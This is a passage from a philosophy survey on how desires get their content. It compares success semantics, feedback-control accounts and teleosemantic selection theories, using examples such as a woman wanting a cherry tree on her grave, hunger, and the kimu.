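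Additional immediate desires would help. On a hot day, Leila might ring the nursery because she wants to feel cooler. A box of cherries wouldn't cool her, but a tree would give her some shade. If B serves both desires, its content has to include whatever would satisfy both, which rules out the box. So how much a belief can be about depends on how many different experiences the agent wants and is prepared to pursue by acting on it. Even then, a plastic tree with cherry-flavoured sweets on it would satisfy both desires as well as a real one. To want a real tree, Leila needs beliefs about what lies behind her experiences. Shojaeenejad leaves to further work how beliefs about causes and the underlying natures of things would get their content in this way.

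### More than she wanted

Chandler raises another objection in a footnote. If true beliefs guarantee that Leila's action will bring about what she wants, they often guarantee other results too. If the nursery does deliver to any address, her call will result in a tree on her grave, but also in a sale for the nursery and a van in the cemetery. The desire principle, as applied in the third step, then implies that she wanted the sale and the van as well.

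Whyte can reply that the principle concerns *any* action the desire would cause. If Leila believed that her sister would plant the tree, she would ask her sister, and there would be no van. Comparing everything she would do given different beliefs rules out the van and the sale as what she desires, because only some of those actions lead to them.

It is harder to exclude what comes with every tree. Wherever Leila gets hers, it will drop leaves on her neighbours' graves, and she may well regret this. To exclude the leaves, we would have to ask what she would do if she believed that some cherry trees never shed any. Presumably she would order one, and if her belief were true, she would get a tree that drops no leaves. So the reply can work, but it relies on what Leila would do given beliefs she has never had and probably never will. It is doubtful that there is always a fact about what she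 would do.

### True beliefs and failed actions

Both principles require that true beliefs guarantee success, but true beliefs rarely do. In Nanay's example, a man rightly believes that there are cookies in the cupboard, but he may fail to get them because he is wrong about where the cupboard is. The usual answer starts with the whole set of beliefs behind an action, then compares the different sets that include a given belief. On this view, the content of his belief about the cookies is whatever it contributes to the success of all the actions it helps to cause.

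But even if everything he believes is true, the cupboard may be locked. Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. Nanay objects that people can act without this belief, as long as they don't believe that something will get in their way. People often try things they think have only some chance of working, and that belief can be true even when the action fails. If we define the extra belief as whatever belief would guarantee success if true, then true beliefs guarantee success by definition, and we learn nothing about content.

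González de Prado Salas (2018) says in *Still Unsuccessful* that the principle could still be informative, because one can go on comparing actions. But the comparison may never isolate the content of a single belief. Suppose a cook believes that the water in a pot is boiling. She can use the water to cook pasta or to calibrate a thermometer at 100°C. Rotten pasta would spoil only the cooking, and enough salt in the water would spoil only the calibration, so neither the freshness of the pasta nor the lack of salt is part of what she believes. But very low air pressure would spoil both, as would somebody knocking over the pot. Comparing more actions might separate these obstacles from the content of her belief but leave others. Small children and animals also have few actions to compare.

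Nanay gives up the guarantee. On his account, a correct representation only has to make success more likely:

Pr(success | the representation is correct) > Pr(success | the representation is incorrect).

This has to hold whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. Nanay doesn't think beliefs meet this condition, since a true belief about the cookies does little to help someone who looks in the wrong room. So he applies it only to "pragmatic representations", the states that immediately guide a movement.

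Nanay's evidence that these are not beliefs comes from a demonstration in science museums. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left, and throw a ball at a basket. They miss at first and then learn to hit it. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they relearn the throw. Nanay argues that their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same throughout, so something else must have changed to improve their aim.

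Nanay's version copes with false beliefs elsewhere in the mind and with locked cupboards. It doesn't answer Chandler, because Nanay gives up trying to extend the account to more complicated attitudes. He says, for example, that the representation guiding a slap concerns the position and angle of a man's face, not who he is. His account might explain how Leila gets her finger to the right button on the telephone, but not what she hopes the call will achieve.

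The account may not succeed even for simple movements. González de Prado Salas imagines a frog that represents a fly as being at a certain point and shoots its tongue there. The frog is more likely to succeed if the fly is at that point, but also if the fly is in the northern hemisphere, assuming that the frog is too. We could choose the condition that raises the probability of success most, but then the frog would also have to represent that no gust of wind will deflect its tongue.

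Shojaeenejad keeps the probabilities but drops the restriction to movements. On this version, a set of beliefs has the content C if C would make the actions the set helps to cause more likely to succeed, whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. The content of a single belief is what all the possible sets containing it have in common. A non-immediate desire is for O if it leads to actions that would make O more likely if the agent's beliefs were true. This account allows for obstacles and still covers wishes about graves and descendants, but González de Prado Salas's criticism seems to apply to it too.

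People also act on beliefs that they only half hold. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) gives the example of Ida, who is 50 per cent confident that *p* and accepts a bet that pays $500 if *p* is false and costs her nothing otherwise. Her action would succeed if *p* were false, so the belief principle seems to assign her belief the opposite content, and replacing guarantees with probabilities doesn't change this. Leila is in a similar position if she pays a second nursery because she half expects the first to let her down. One could ask what she would do if she were certain, but few people are certain about what will happen after they die.

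Replacing guarantees with probabilities also makes it harder to say what a desire is for. Suppose that everything Leila believes about the nursery is true, but cherry trees sometimes die after planting. Her call makes it more likely that there will be a living tree on her grave, but it raises the probability of there being a tree there, dead or alive, even more. If her desire is for whatever her actions make more likely, it is for both outcomes. If it is for the outcome whose probability they raise most, it is for a tree, whether or not the tree is alive.

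## Desires as targets in a control loop

Success semantics concerns when an action would work, and Whyte's conditions concern what happens after it has worked, but feedback can also guide an action while it is under way. If someone slides the bowl to the left as Leila reaches for a cherry, her hand follows it. According to control theories, the goal of such a movement is the result that the corrections serve to bring about. On the matching account of desire, Leila wants whatever she keeps correcting her behaviour to achieve.

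### Signals from the goal

People built devices that correct their own errors long before anyone used them to explain the mind. Mayr's *The Origins of Feedback Control* (1970) traces the idea back to water clocks, thermostats and mechanisms for controlling windmills. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow 1943) used such machines to explain what it is for behaviour to have a purpose.

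"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow 1943) defines behaviour as purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving thing reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock's own behaviour isn't purposeful, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target does have a purpose of its own.

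This kind of steering is negative feedback. The gap between the torpedo's present state and its goal controls what it does next, which limits movements that would carry it past the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, because signals from the goal have to direct it "at some time". They didn't require the signals to continue throughout the behaviour. A frog's strike at a fly is probably over before a new signal from its eye could reach its muscles, yet they classed the strike as purposeful. Presumably the strike is directed by signals the frog received before it struck.

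Feedback can also increase errors. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, may seem normal at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare him to a machine that overshoots its target and then overshoots further in the other direction. The patient's purpose is to bring the glass to his mouth, but his corrections prevent this. So even in their own examples, the goal can't simply be the state that a system's corrections lead to.

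### How a loop holds a value steady

Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960), in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, modelled a whole person as a hierarchy of feedback loops. Their model is an early version of what is now perceptual control theory. Each loop has four stages:

1. A sensor turns something in the environment into a reading, *p*.
2. A comparator subtracts the reading from a reference value, *r*. The difference, *r* − *p*, is the error.
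3. The error drives the output, *o*, which acts on the environment.
4. The output changes the reading, and so do disturbances from elsewhere, *d*.

The paper leaves open how each stage responds to the one before. In the simplest case, each multiplies its input by a constant, and the loop settles where both of these equations hold:

*o* = *G*(*r* − *p*)

*p* = *Fo* + *d*

*G* is how strongly the system responds to an error, and *F* is how much its output changes the reading. Substituting for *o* gives

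*p* = (*GFr* + *d*) / (1 + *GF*).

Suppose a room has a reference value of 20°C and a heater whose power rises with the error, and let *GF* be 99. The temperature the room would have without heating is *d*. On a freezing day, when *d* = 0, the reading settles at 1980/100 = 19.8. On a milder day, when *d* = 10, it settles at 1990/100 = 19.9. The ten-degree disturbance moves the reading by only a tenth of a degree because the heater adds 19.8 degrees on the freezing day but only 9.9 on the milder one. If the heater had kept its freezing-day power on the milder day, the room would have reached 29.8.

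Control loops are attractive as models of purpose because a heater in such a loop can vary its output a great deal while the temperature hardly changes. Similarly, if Leila wants cherries, she may walk to the stall in fine weather and take the bus when it rains, but she comes home with cherries either way.

The reading settles at 19.8°C, slightly below the target of 20°C, because the heater would stop if there were no error. The target remains 20°C even if the heater breaks down and the room cools to 5°C. A theory of desire needs the same distinction between what someone is aiming at and where she ends up, so it should appeal to the reference value rather than the actual value.

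In Powers and colleagues' model, only the lowest loops act directly on the world outside the nervous system. Higher loops set reference values for the loops below them. Leila's desire to eat a cherry might set a target position for her hand, and the loop that controls her hand might set targets for individual muscles. The reference values are recordings of past sensory signals, or combinations of these recordings. If a recording reaches a higher loop in place of a fresh signal, the goal will seem to have been achieved when nothing has happened, so there is felt satisfaction without fulfilment. Powers and colleagues compare this to dreaming.

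The recordings explain the content of a desire by the content of an earlier perception, which also needs explaining. If Leila's desire is for the taste of cherries because its reference value is a copy of the signal she received when she last tasted them, a theory of content must still explain why that signal represented the taste of cherries.

### Push it and see

On the control account, a desire sets a reference value, and its content is the condition in which the reading would match that value. An outsider can't see the reference value, but Powers and colleagues describe a way to find it. The observer guesses which variable the system is controlling and disturbs it gently enough that the system could counteract the change. If the system's behaviour cancels the disturbance, the guess may be right. The observer then tries every other kind of disturbance he can think of. If the variable stays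 the same throughout, he can be fairly sure of his guess, and he also knows the value at which the system is holding the variable.

This test easily rules out the perverse interpreter's claim that Leila wants olives. If we put olives where the cherries were and move the cherries to the other end of the table, she reaches across the table for the cherries. We don't have to wait until she has eaten something to see whether her desire ends.

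The test also gives the right answer about the punch in the stomach. A punch may end the search for an apple, but the searcher doesn't correct his movements towards being punched. If the fist is about to miss, he does nothing to get in its way. The same goes for Abe, who wanted to kill Kay and grew so nervous that he let go of her rope. If Kay had been hanging just above a ledge, Abe's fingers would have slipped in the same way, and no further movement would have corrected for the ledge. His desire did not control his loss of grip, and we can say this without using the word "intentionally".

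Some psychologists doubt that feedback controls as much behaviour as the theory requires. IAPCT's *Objections to PCT Answered*, a page from an association that promotes the theory, mentions the common objections that feedback is too slow for many movements and that animals can act without sensory input. One possible answer is that fast movements run without feedback at the lowest level, while a higher level issues the commands and perceives the results. This seems enough for an account of desire. Leila's hand may move too quickly for her to correct it, but if she misses the cherry she will reach again.

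The imitation cherries are more of a problem. If someone replaces Leila's cherries with imitations she can't tell from real ones, she doesn't resist, so by this test she wasn't controlling for real cherries. Powers and colleagues accepted the general point, writing that the effects a feedback system actually has on the environment are "of no concern at all to the feedback system", since it responds only to its own signals. For example, a thermostat whose sensor reads two degrees too high will keep the room two degrees too cold.

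### Missing goals and surplus goals

Suppose Leila searches the kitchen for cherries when there are none in the house. No cherry is sending her signals, and she never enters the relation to a cherry that was supposed to be her goal. Between them, the philosophers Richard Taylor and Israel Scheffler raised two objections to Rosenblueth and colleagues: this one, and that one piece of behaviour can fit several goals.

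Perceptual control theory can explain Leila's search of the empty kitchen, because it treats the goal as a signal inside her that exists whether or not anything in the kitchen matches it. But Rosenblueth and colleagues had hoped to study purpose from outside, by relating an object's inputs to its outputs. If the goal is an inner signal, we still need an account of what the signal is about, because the signal alone doesn't determine this. A position on a heater's dial means 20°C only because of how the sensor responds to temperature, and the same position would mean something else with a different sensor.

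An inner signal also doesn't help with desires that people can't act on. A woman may want her friend to recover but have no way to bring this about, so her behaviour can't reduce the error or counteract a decline in her friend's health. She would no doubt act if she could. But if that gives her desire its content, the content depends on a control loop that she would have in other circumstances, and a defender of the account has to say which circumstances.

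The control theory handles Leila's desire for a cherry tree on her grave better than one might expect. Whyte's conditions implied that she wanted a letter from the cemetery, but the control theorist can disturb the connection between the letter and the tree. If Leila hears that the cemetery sends such letters but never plants anything, she will start ringing nurseries again even though she still has her letter, so the letter was not her target. But the observer has disturbed only her beliefs. The news is bad news about a tree only if those beliefs are about a tree, and the test can't show that they are.

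Every correction that brings Leila's hand closer to the cherry also brings it closer to the bowl, so her behaviour fits more than one goal. The test works well here, since one can take the cherry out of the bowl and see which of them her hand follows. Some of the remaining goals don't compete, because they are on different levels. Powers and colleagues expected observers to interpret the same behaviour at many levels, "each quite correctly". Leila controls the position of her hand, whether she gets to eat a cherry and, given her reasons for preferring real ones, perhaps also her health. She could want all of these.

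The test is less helpful when two variables change together under every disturbance the observer has thought of. Trying more disturbances will make his guess more probable, but it can't exclude a variable he has never thought of. This limits what he can know, but it needn't mean there is no fact about what Leila wants. On the control account, however, that fact consists in what her loop would defend, and it would defend both variables equally well, at least for imitation cherries.

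By the 1970s, philosophers were also asking what "feedback" means. William Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, pointed out that Taylor, Scheffler and others had criticised the cybernetic account of purpose, but that its central concept, feedback, had gone largely unexamined. Around the same time, Thomas Simon, in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, observed that most writers on words like "function" and "goal" had tried to show that one could replace them with words that don't refer to purposes. If "feedback" and "error" already presuppose a goal, replacing "goal" with them does little to remove the reference to purposes.

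The equations show why this is a worry. In the formula for *p*, the reference value and the disturbance are both just terms in a sum, with different weights (99/100 for *r* and 1/100 for *d* in the heated room). If the reference value is defined as whatever has the large weight, then a marble in a steep bowl on a windy day has one too. When the bowl moves, the marble's resting place moves with it, while the wind shifts it only slightly. The definition therefore makes the lowest point of the bowl the marble's reference value, which implies that the marble wants to be there.

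### The marble in the bowl

Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, thinks the whole feedback approach fails because it counts a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl as goal-directed. Philosophers such as Ernest Nagel recognised goal-directed systems by their ability to reach the same state from different starting points and along different paths, and to adjust when something threatens to push them away from it. The marble does both, as does a pendulum coming to rest, and Nagel himself admitted that almost any process that restores an equilibrium would qualify.

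The usual response is that marbles and pendulums are too simple to have goals. Bedau examines six ways to require more complexity, several of them drawn from Nagel.

| Proposed requirement | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because temperature changes the length of the band |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | A steel pendulum with a magnet underneath meets it |
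| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood fail it, because each responds to the water level separately |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most real goal-directed systems fail it, because they keep the two in balance |
| The forces are independent except for the balance that the system itself creates | The marble meets it, because the balance depends on the bowl and disappears if the bowl shatters |
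| The causal link from disturbance to correction is not simple and direct | Someone could make the length of a pendulum depend on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

Rosenblueth and colleagues could also have ruled out the marble because they counted only "active" behaviour as purposeful, meaning behaviour for which the object itself supplies the energy. A marble rolls back using the energy of the push that displaced it. But this requirement doesn't rule out a candle flame, which burns its own wax and straightens up after every draught, though nobody thinks it has the goal of standing upright.

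Bedau himself holds that marbles lack goals because nothing benefits from what they do. If an animal had an organ of balance made from something like a marble in a bowl, the physics would be the same, but the marble's return to the bottom would help the animal stay upright, and it would make sense to say what the organ is for. People who use a marble in a bowl to measure how stable a surface is likewise make it part of a goal-directed system. In Bedau's sense, something is good for a plant if the plant has interests of its own and the thing promotes them. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but it isn't good for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though more water keeps the whirlpool going.

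A naturalist may object that there are no values in nature. Bedau replies that we can investigate a plant's health empirically, unlike, say, justice. He also considers the objection that his account is circular, since some philosophers explain a thing's good by its natural goals. He thinks two concepts can clarify each other even if each is used to explain the other.

That reply is weaker when applied to desire. On many views, what is good for a person depends at least partly on what she wants. If so, we can't explain what Leila's desires are for by first finding out what is good for her. People also want things that are bad for them. A smoker's search for a cigarette is as goal-directed as a woodpecker's search for grubs, though only the woodpecker benefits. Even when there is a benefit, it doesn't determine the content of the desire. Grubs are good for the woodpecker because they nourish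 it, but it could be looking for grubs or for nourishment. Bedau claims only that value is part of what equilibrium systems lack. He may be right, but that would leave the question of content open.

### Is hunger a target?

Hunger seems the best candidate for a desire that is a target in a control loop. An animal's body keeps its energy stores near a certain level. When they fall, the animal gets hungry and eats, and the stores recover. On the control account, hunger should therefore be a desire for the stores to be at that level.

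Matthen (2023), in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, argues that hunger is simply a desire to eat. In his example, a hungry dog eats what is in its bowl without knowing that this will restore its energy or make it less hungry. Eating does not have to end the hunger, either. Matthen imagines an organism that is always hungry and eats all the time, much as it breathes.

Hunger isn't just an error signal either. Some regulation is "feed-forward", meaning it begins before there is an error to correct. An animal curls up in cold air before its body temperature has dropped. Similarly, people get hungry at their usual mealtimes, when they smell something delicious, when they are in company, or when they believe they ate less than usual at their last meal. They also have to stop eating before the body's stores are full, because food takes so long to reach the stores that anyone who waited would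 eat for hours and take in far too much. Matthen concludes that hunger is part of a strategy for keeping stored energy at a healthy level over time. The purpose of the strategy is to maintain that level, but the hungry animal's desire is to eat.

Timothy Schroeder, whose theory connects desire with reward, comes closer to the control account. As Matthen reports, Schroeder takes hunger to be a fleeting desire that derives from a standing desire to keep energy stores steady. He attributes this standing desire to the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps to regulate the body. This implies that the reward is the return to a steady state, not the meal. Matthen finds this implausible, because food and sweets are rewards even for rats, and blood sugar recovers only after a delay. If someone hungry in a strange city wanders down a side street and finds something delicious, she will be more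 inclined to go there the next time she is hungry in that city, and she seems to have learned this from the eating.

In *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, Butlin (2017) argues that hunger is a basic drive rather than a desire. He argues from experiments in which animals learn how much an outcome is worth that drives and desires influence action differently. In a 1992 experiment, Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while they were not hungry. When he later made them hungry, they visited the food tray more often, but they pressed the lever more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. If hunger were a desire to eat, one would expect a hungry rat that has learned what the lever does to press it.

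Matthen could say that these rats had the desire but didn't yet know that this food would be any good to them when they were hungry. But this conflicts with his view that a hungry animal needs no such knowledge to be motivated. The visits to the tray fit his view better, since they show hunger affecting behaviour immediately. His stated answer to Schroeder and Butlin is that they mean something different by a "derived" desire. For Matthen, a desire is derived only if the subject reasons her way to it from another desire, and nobody becomes hungry by reasoning. He may be right about the word, but this doesn't explain why the rats didn't press the lever.

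The control account is wrong if either Matthen or Butlin is right. Matthen holds that a hungry animal wants to eat, and that the level its body regulates is not what it wants. Butlin holds that hunger changes how rewarding food is, and that an animal acquires a desire for a particular food by eating it.

Perceptual control theory is compatible with a version of this second view. Powers and colleagues distinguish learned loops from an inborn system that monitors the state of the body. When a bodily state such as the need for food departs from its inborn reference value, this system starts to reorganise the learned loops more or less at random, and it slows down or stops when a new arrangement happens to reduce the error. A loop for getting cherries could arise in this way without controlling the energy level, so the animal could want cherries and not a certain level of stored energy. But if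 the bodily error only helps to explain how the desire arose, it doesn't determine what the desire is for, and the control theorist has to look for the content in the learned loop.

### Goals that keep an agent going

The thermostat is still a problem, since few people believe that it wants anything. *Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* (2025) tries to exclude it by adding conditions to feedback control. The system must maintain its own organisation, have variables whose stability counts as success, respond appropriately in many different circumstances, change with experience, and have enough possible responses to match the disturbances it faces. Thermostats fail several of these conditions. Yet the paper also places the thermostat at the lowest level of directedness, and it concedes that the account covers only how systems behave *as if* they were about something. The account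 is therefore not enough to establish what Leila's desire is really for.

Other writers start from the fact that living things have to keep themselves alive. *Grounds for Cognition* holds that organisms have goals because their genes program them to maintain and replicate themselves. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain goals instead by how the organism works now. They agree that a goal can't just be the state that a system settles into. If it were, no system could fail to reach its goal, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die.

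For Barandiaran and Rama, what makes failure possible is a web of habits. A habit strengthens itself with repetition, as a river deepens its own bed. On its own it is more like a parasite than an agent, but many habits that depend on one another can form a whole that has to meet certain conditions in order to continue. An action can then go well or badly for this whole. Its goals are nested, and each serves as a means to a more general one, with the maintenance of the whole at the top. To count as goal-directed, behaviour has to meet requirements from beginning to end:

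- *At the start*, the goal must already be shaping what the agent does. If someone finds a €50 note on a walk, this doesn't turn the walk into a search for money.
- *Along the way*, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances and find another route if something is blocking this one.
- *At the end*, success must lead on to something else. After a failure, the agent must adjust, try another method, or give up in a way that makes a difference to what she does next.

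The requirement about endings adds the most to the control account. A robot that stops and records "failed" does not meet it, because nothing else about the robot changes. The requirement also allows goals that nobody can reach. Barandiaran and Rama describe a bird that keeps flying towards a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, and a musician who still practises with a demolished concert hall in mind.

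Barandiaran and Rama apply their account to a mistake that babies make between about 8 and 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A, and the baby finds it. After this has happened at least three times, the adult hides the toy in place B while the baby watches. A few seconds later, the baby reaches for A. The arm corrects its course towards A, so its movements alone would suggest that A is the target. On Barandiaran and Rama's view, the baby wants the toy, but a habit of reaching for A no longer serves that goal. They cite experiments that fit this reading. More practice with A makes the error more robust, and babies who sit for the first searches do much better if they stand for the search at B. A change of posture seems more likely to disrupt a habit than to change what a baby wants.

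The account also handles the smoker better than Bedau's does. It measures success by the web of habits, not by the smoker's health, and each cigarette strengthens a habit that many of his others may have become tied to. But if he now wants to quit, doing so will break up part of the web that is supposed to give his actions their goals. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that the rest of his life, including his children and his morning run, depends on his quitting. That may be true of this smoker, but another might want to quit just to find out whether he can.

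## Selection history and the function of a desire

Barandiaran and Rama explain an organism's goals by how it works now, whereas teleosemantics usually explains them by the past. On the best-known versions, Leila's desire is for whatever earlier desires of its kind brought about, provided that their doing so helps explain why she has such desires.

### What a gland is for

The pineal gland in the brain releases the hormone melatonin when the light fades. According to the *selected effects* theory, this is the gland's function if natural selection favoured earlier pineal glands because releasing melatonin helped animals to survive and reproduce. The gland also adds a little weight to the head, but this is not its function, because natural selection did not favour it for its weight.

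The gland keeps its function even if damage prevents it from releasing anything, because its function depends on what earlier glands did. Its abilities depend on its present condition, and if it can't perform its function, it is malfunctioning. Ruth Millikan calls functions of this kind "proper functions" and writes that their definition "looks to history rather than merely to present properties or dispositions".

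A trait can have a function that it rarely performs. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, as David Papineau points out in *Teleosemantics* (2016), but their function is still to fertilise one. A trait can also lose a function. Natural selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but a penguin's flippers aren't for flying. Some philosophers therefore consider only recent selection when deciding what a trait's function is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004).

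### From glands to desires

Papineau applies this idea to desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that a desire's content is "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce". Thirst led earlier animals to drink, and drinking kept them alive, so thirst is for water.

Millikan reaches a similar view from a more general theory, in which every representation passes from a producer to a consumer. When a honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, the length and direction of her run vary with the distance and direction of the nectar, and the watching bees fly off accordingly. For Millikan, the dance both describes where the nectar is and directs the other bees to it. A desire only directs, and its content is the state of affairs it has the function of bringing about by guiding the systems that respond to it.

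The appeal to selection history deals with several cases that troubled Whyte. Leila's desire can be for cherries even if she never gets any, just as a sperm can be for fertilising an egg it never reaches. A punch can end her appetite, but no one has inherited or learned an appetite because it led to punches, so her desire is not for a punch. Whyte also needed to say which conditions were "normal" without mentioning what the agent wants. Millikan can say that they are the conditions in which earlier systems of the same kind did whatever led selection to favour them. Those conditions may be rare now, so the theory can allow for a town full of imitation cherries.

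Papineau explains the contents of beliefs much as Whyte does. The two philosophers differ over how the first desires get their content.

### Learning as a kind of selection

Natural selection can't have favoured a desire for something that didn't exist until last year. Most teleosemanticists therefore also count learning as a source of functions.

Fred Dretske's account begins with *indication*. A brain state indicates cherries if, given certain background conditions, it occurs only when there are cherries. Indication can't be mistaken, since a state that occurs without cherries doesn't indicate them. Suppose that, when Leila was small, one of her brain states indicated cherries, and reaching for things while in this state got her something she liked. Learning then gave the state control over her reaching *because* it indicated cherries. In Dretske's terms, learning recruited the state, which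 thereby acquired the function of indicating cherries. If a plastic cherry later produces the same state, the state fails to perform this function, and Leila misrepresents what is in front of her. This explains the content of the state that guides her reaching. For Dretske, her desire plays an earlier role by making cherries rewarding.

Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, describe how selection within a brain might give a neural connection a function. They imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things aren't. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers eating. The rat gets food when it eats something red and nothing when it tries something blue, so the connection from the "red" neuron survives and the other disappears. The surviving connection now has the function of causing the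 rat to eat, because that effect is why it survived. Real brains are far more complicated, but Garson and Papineau cite evidence that bursts of dopamine after an unexpected reward strengthen the connections that helped to produce the reward.

This story may count as selection even though nothing in it reproduces. Garson, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that an activity can become a trait's function by helping the trait last longer than others in the same population. Justine Kingsbury objected that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, though hardness isn't a function of rocks. Garson and Papineau reply that the rocks aren't competing. One rock's erosion makes no difference to its neighbours, whereas a connection between neurons often survives by outcompeting another. Requiring competition seems reasonable, and it preserves what matters for a theory of desire,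 namely that the connection is still there because of its results.

Nicholas Shea's theory goes further. It concerns representation in general and starts from outcomes that a system produces *robustly*, meaning in response to different inputs and in varying circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't do so robustly, but one that also responds to changes in light just about qualifies. The outcome must usually be *stabilised* as well. Natural selection or learning can stabilise an outcome, and so can the outcome's own contribution to keeping the organism alive, even if the organism never reproduces or learns anything. Finally, the system must produce the outcome using internal states that carry information about the world or mirror its structure.

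The marble in the bowl may produce its outcome robustly, but the outcome isn't stabilised, because the marble's past returns to the bottom don't explain why it is there or why it rolls as it does.

Selection theories are closely related to feedback accounts. Natural selection is feedback on a lineage, because the results of a trait affect how many later animals have it, and learning is feedback on an individual. Whyte and Papineau could agree on every detail of how Leila learned to visit the cherry stall. But for Whyte, the content of her desire depends on what would end it and reinforce her behaviour now, while for Papineau it depends on what earlier desires did. In ordinary life the two theories nearly always imply the same content, because people's present dispositions largely result from their past.

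### Sugar and sweetener

Leila craves something sweet and drinks a sugar-free lemonade that contains artificial sweetener. The craving stops, and she buys the same brand next time. By Whyte's conditions, she got what she craved. A selection theorist will ask why people have such cravings. Presumably they spread because they led our ancestors to eat fruit and honey, which supplied energy. If so, the craving may be for sugar, in which case the lemonade stopped the craving without satisfying it.

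But selection favoured these cravings for a series of effects. They led people to put sweet things in their mouths, which led to a sweet taste, the absorption of sugar, a supply of energy and, in the end, more children. According to the *indeterminacy objection*, a desire's history doesn't determine which of these effects is its content. Karen Neander raised the same difficulty about functions in general, using the example of an imaginary herd of antelope. A change in their haemoglobin lets them take up more oxygen, so they can climb to richer pasture, stay healthier and leave more offspring, and selection favours the change for all of these effects.

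Papineau borrows his reply from Neander. Each part of a system has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it contributes at the level where we treat it as a single unit. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. If the lungs fail, no oxygen circulates, but the heart still performs its function. Similarly, the specific function of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and the desire can perform that function even if the stomach malfunctions and the water does no good.

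This rules out survival and reproduction as the content of Leila's craving, but it doesn't settle the case of the sweetener. By analogy with thirst, the craving is for sugar in the body. But it gets sugar there by getting a sweet taste into the mouth, so the taste is the more immediate effect. If we choose the content that way, thirst should be a desire for a wet mouth. Papineau needs a reason why thirst is for water instead, and the example of the heart doesn't provide one.

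Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu illustrates a similar problem. The kimu are colour-blind animals, but a mutation gives some of them an inner state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Pietroski thinks the kimu want to see something red. If someone puts a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will run eagerly towards it. On Millikan's theory, their inner state represents a place without snorf, though a kimu might not recognise a snorf if it met one.

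Millikan accepts this result. Nutritiousness is invisible, so she asks how a tortoise could represent food if animals could represent only properties that affect their senses. Carolyn Price adds that wanting to avoid predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. But a theory of content should identify the reasons an animal has, even if there are better ones. Neander's own theory supports Pietroski's view of what the kimu see. She holds that a perceptual state represents what the system evolved to respond to, and the kimu's eyes never responded to the absence of snorf. She doesn't offer this as a theory of desire, but if it were extended to Leila's craving, the content would be sweetness, because that is what her tongue detects.

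Learning can sometimes settle what a desire is for when evolution leaves this open. If Leila has tried sweet lemonade with and without sugar on long walks, only the sugared kind revives her, and she now craves lemonade on walks because of that effect, then the history of her craving there distinguishes sugar from sweetness. Dretske looked to learning for a more general solution. He illustrated the problem with a bacterium that steers by tiny internal magnets, which normally lead it down to water without oxygen, where it thrives. A bar magnet can draw it up to its death. The bacterium's history doesn't show whether its magnets are for indicating the absence of oxygen or the direction of a magnetic field. Dretske suggested that an animal's states have a definite content if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. Leila can learn to find cherries by their colour, their smell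 or the sign on a stall, and cherries are the only thing that all these methods detect. Critics disagree about whether this solution works, and it would also leave the states of animals that can't learn without definite content.

One can also accept some indeterminacy. Karl Bergman argues that the indeterminacy in simple animals resembles ordinary vagueness and needn't spread to human thought. Indeterminacy seems fine for a frog, but it is harder to accept for Leila, who may have picked that lemonade precisely because it contains no sugar. It would be strange to tell her that she didn't get the sweet drink she wanted.

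The feedback account therefore gives the better answer about the sweetener. It is also easier to test, because we can give Leila sweetness and sugar separately and see how she responds, whereas her ancestors nearly always got both together. But the selection account does better when a substitute is plainly a mistake. A seabird might fill its stomach with plastic pellets, stop feeding, and return to the same beach when it is next hungry. By Whyte's conditions, it wanted the pellets, but a selection theorist can say that it wanted food and didn't get any.

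### Wanting a yacht

None of Leila's ancestors wanted a yacht, and she has never been on one. If she starts wanting one today, neither natural selection nor learning has had a chance to favour that desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more elaborate example, in which John wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. It also mentions desires whose fulfilment could never have led selection or learning to favour them, such as a desire for sunny weather or to change the past.

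Papineau could reply that such desires consist of concepts that already have contents. Once Leila can think about boats and about owning things, she can combine these concepts into a desire that nobody has had before. This reply works like Whyte's use of basic desires to explain more complex ones, so it faces the same question of how concepts extend beyond the simple desires in which they began.

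Millikan answers that new things can inherit functions from whatever produces them. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains this with a chameleon, assuming that chameleons change colour to hide. The mechanism in the chameleon's skin has the *relational* function of matching whatever the chameleon is sitting on, rather than the function of producing green or brown. On a green leaf, that means producing green. The green colour then has the *derived* function of hiding the chameleon on this leaf, and it would have such a function even if no chameleon had ever been that shade before.

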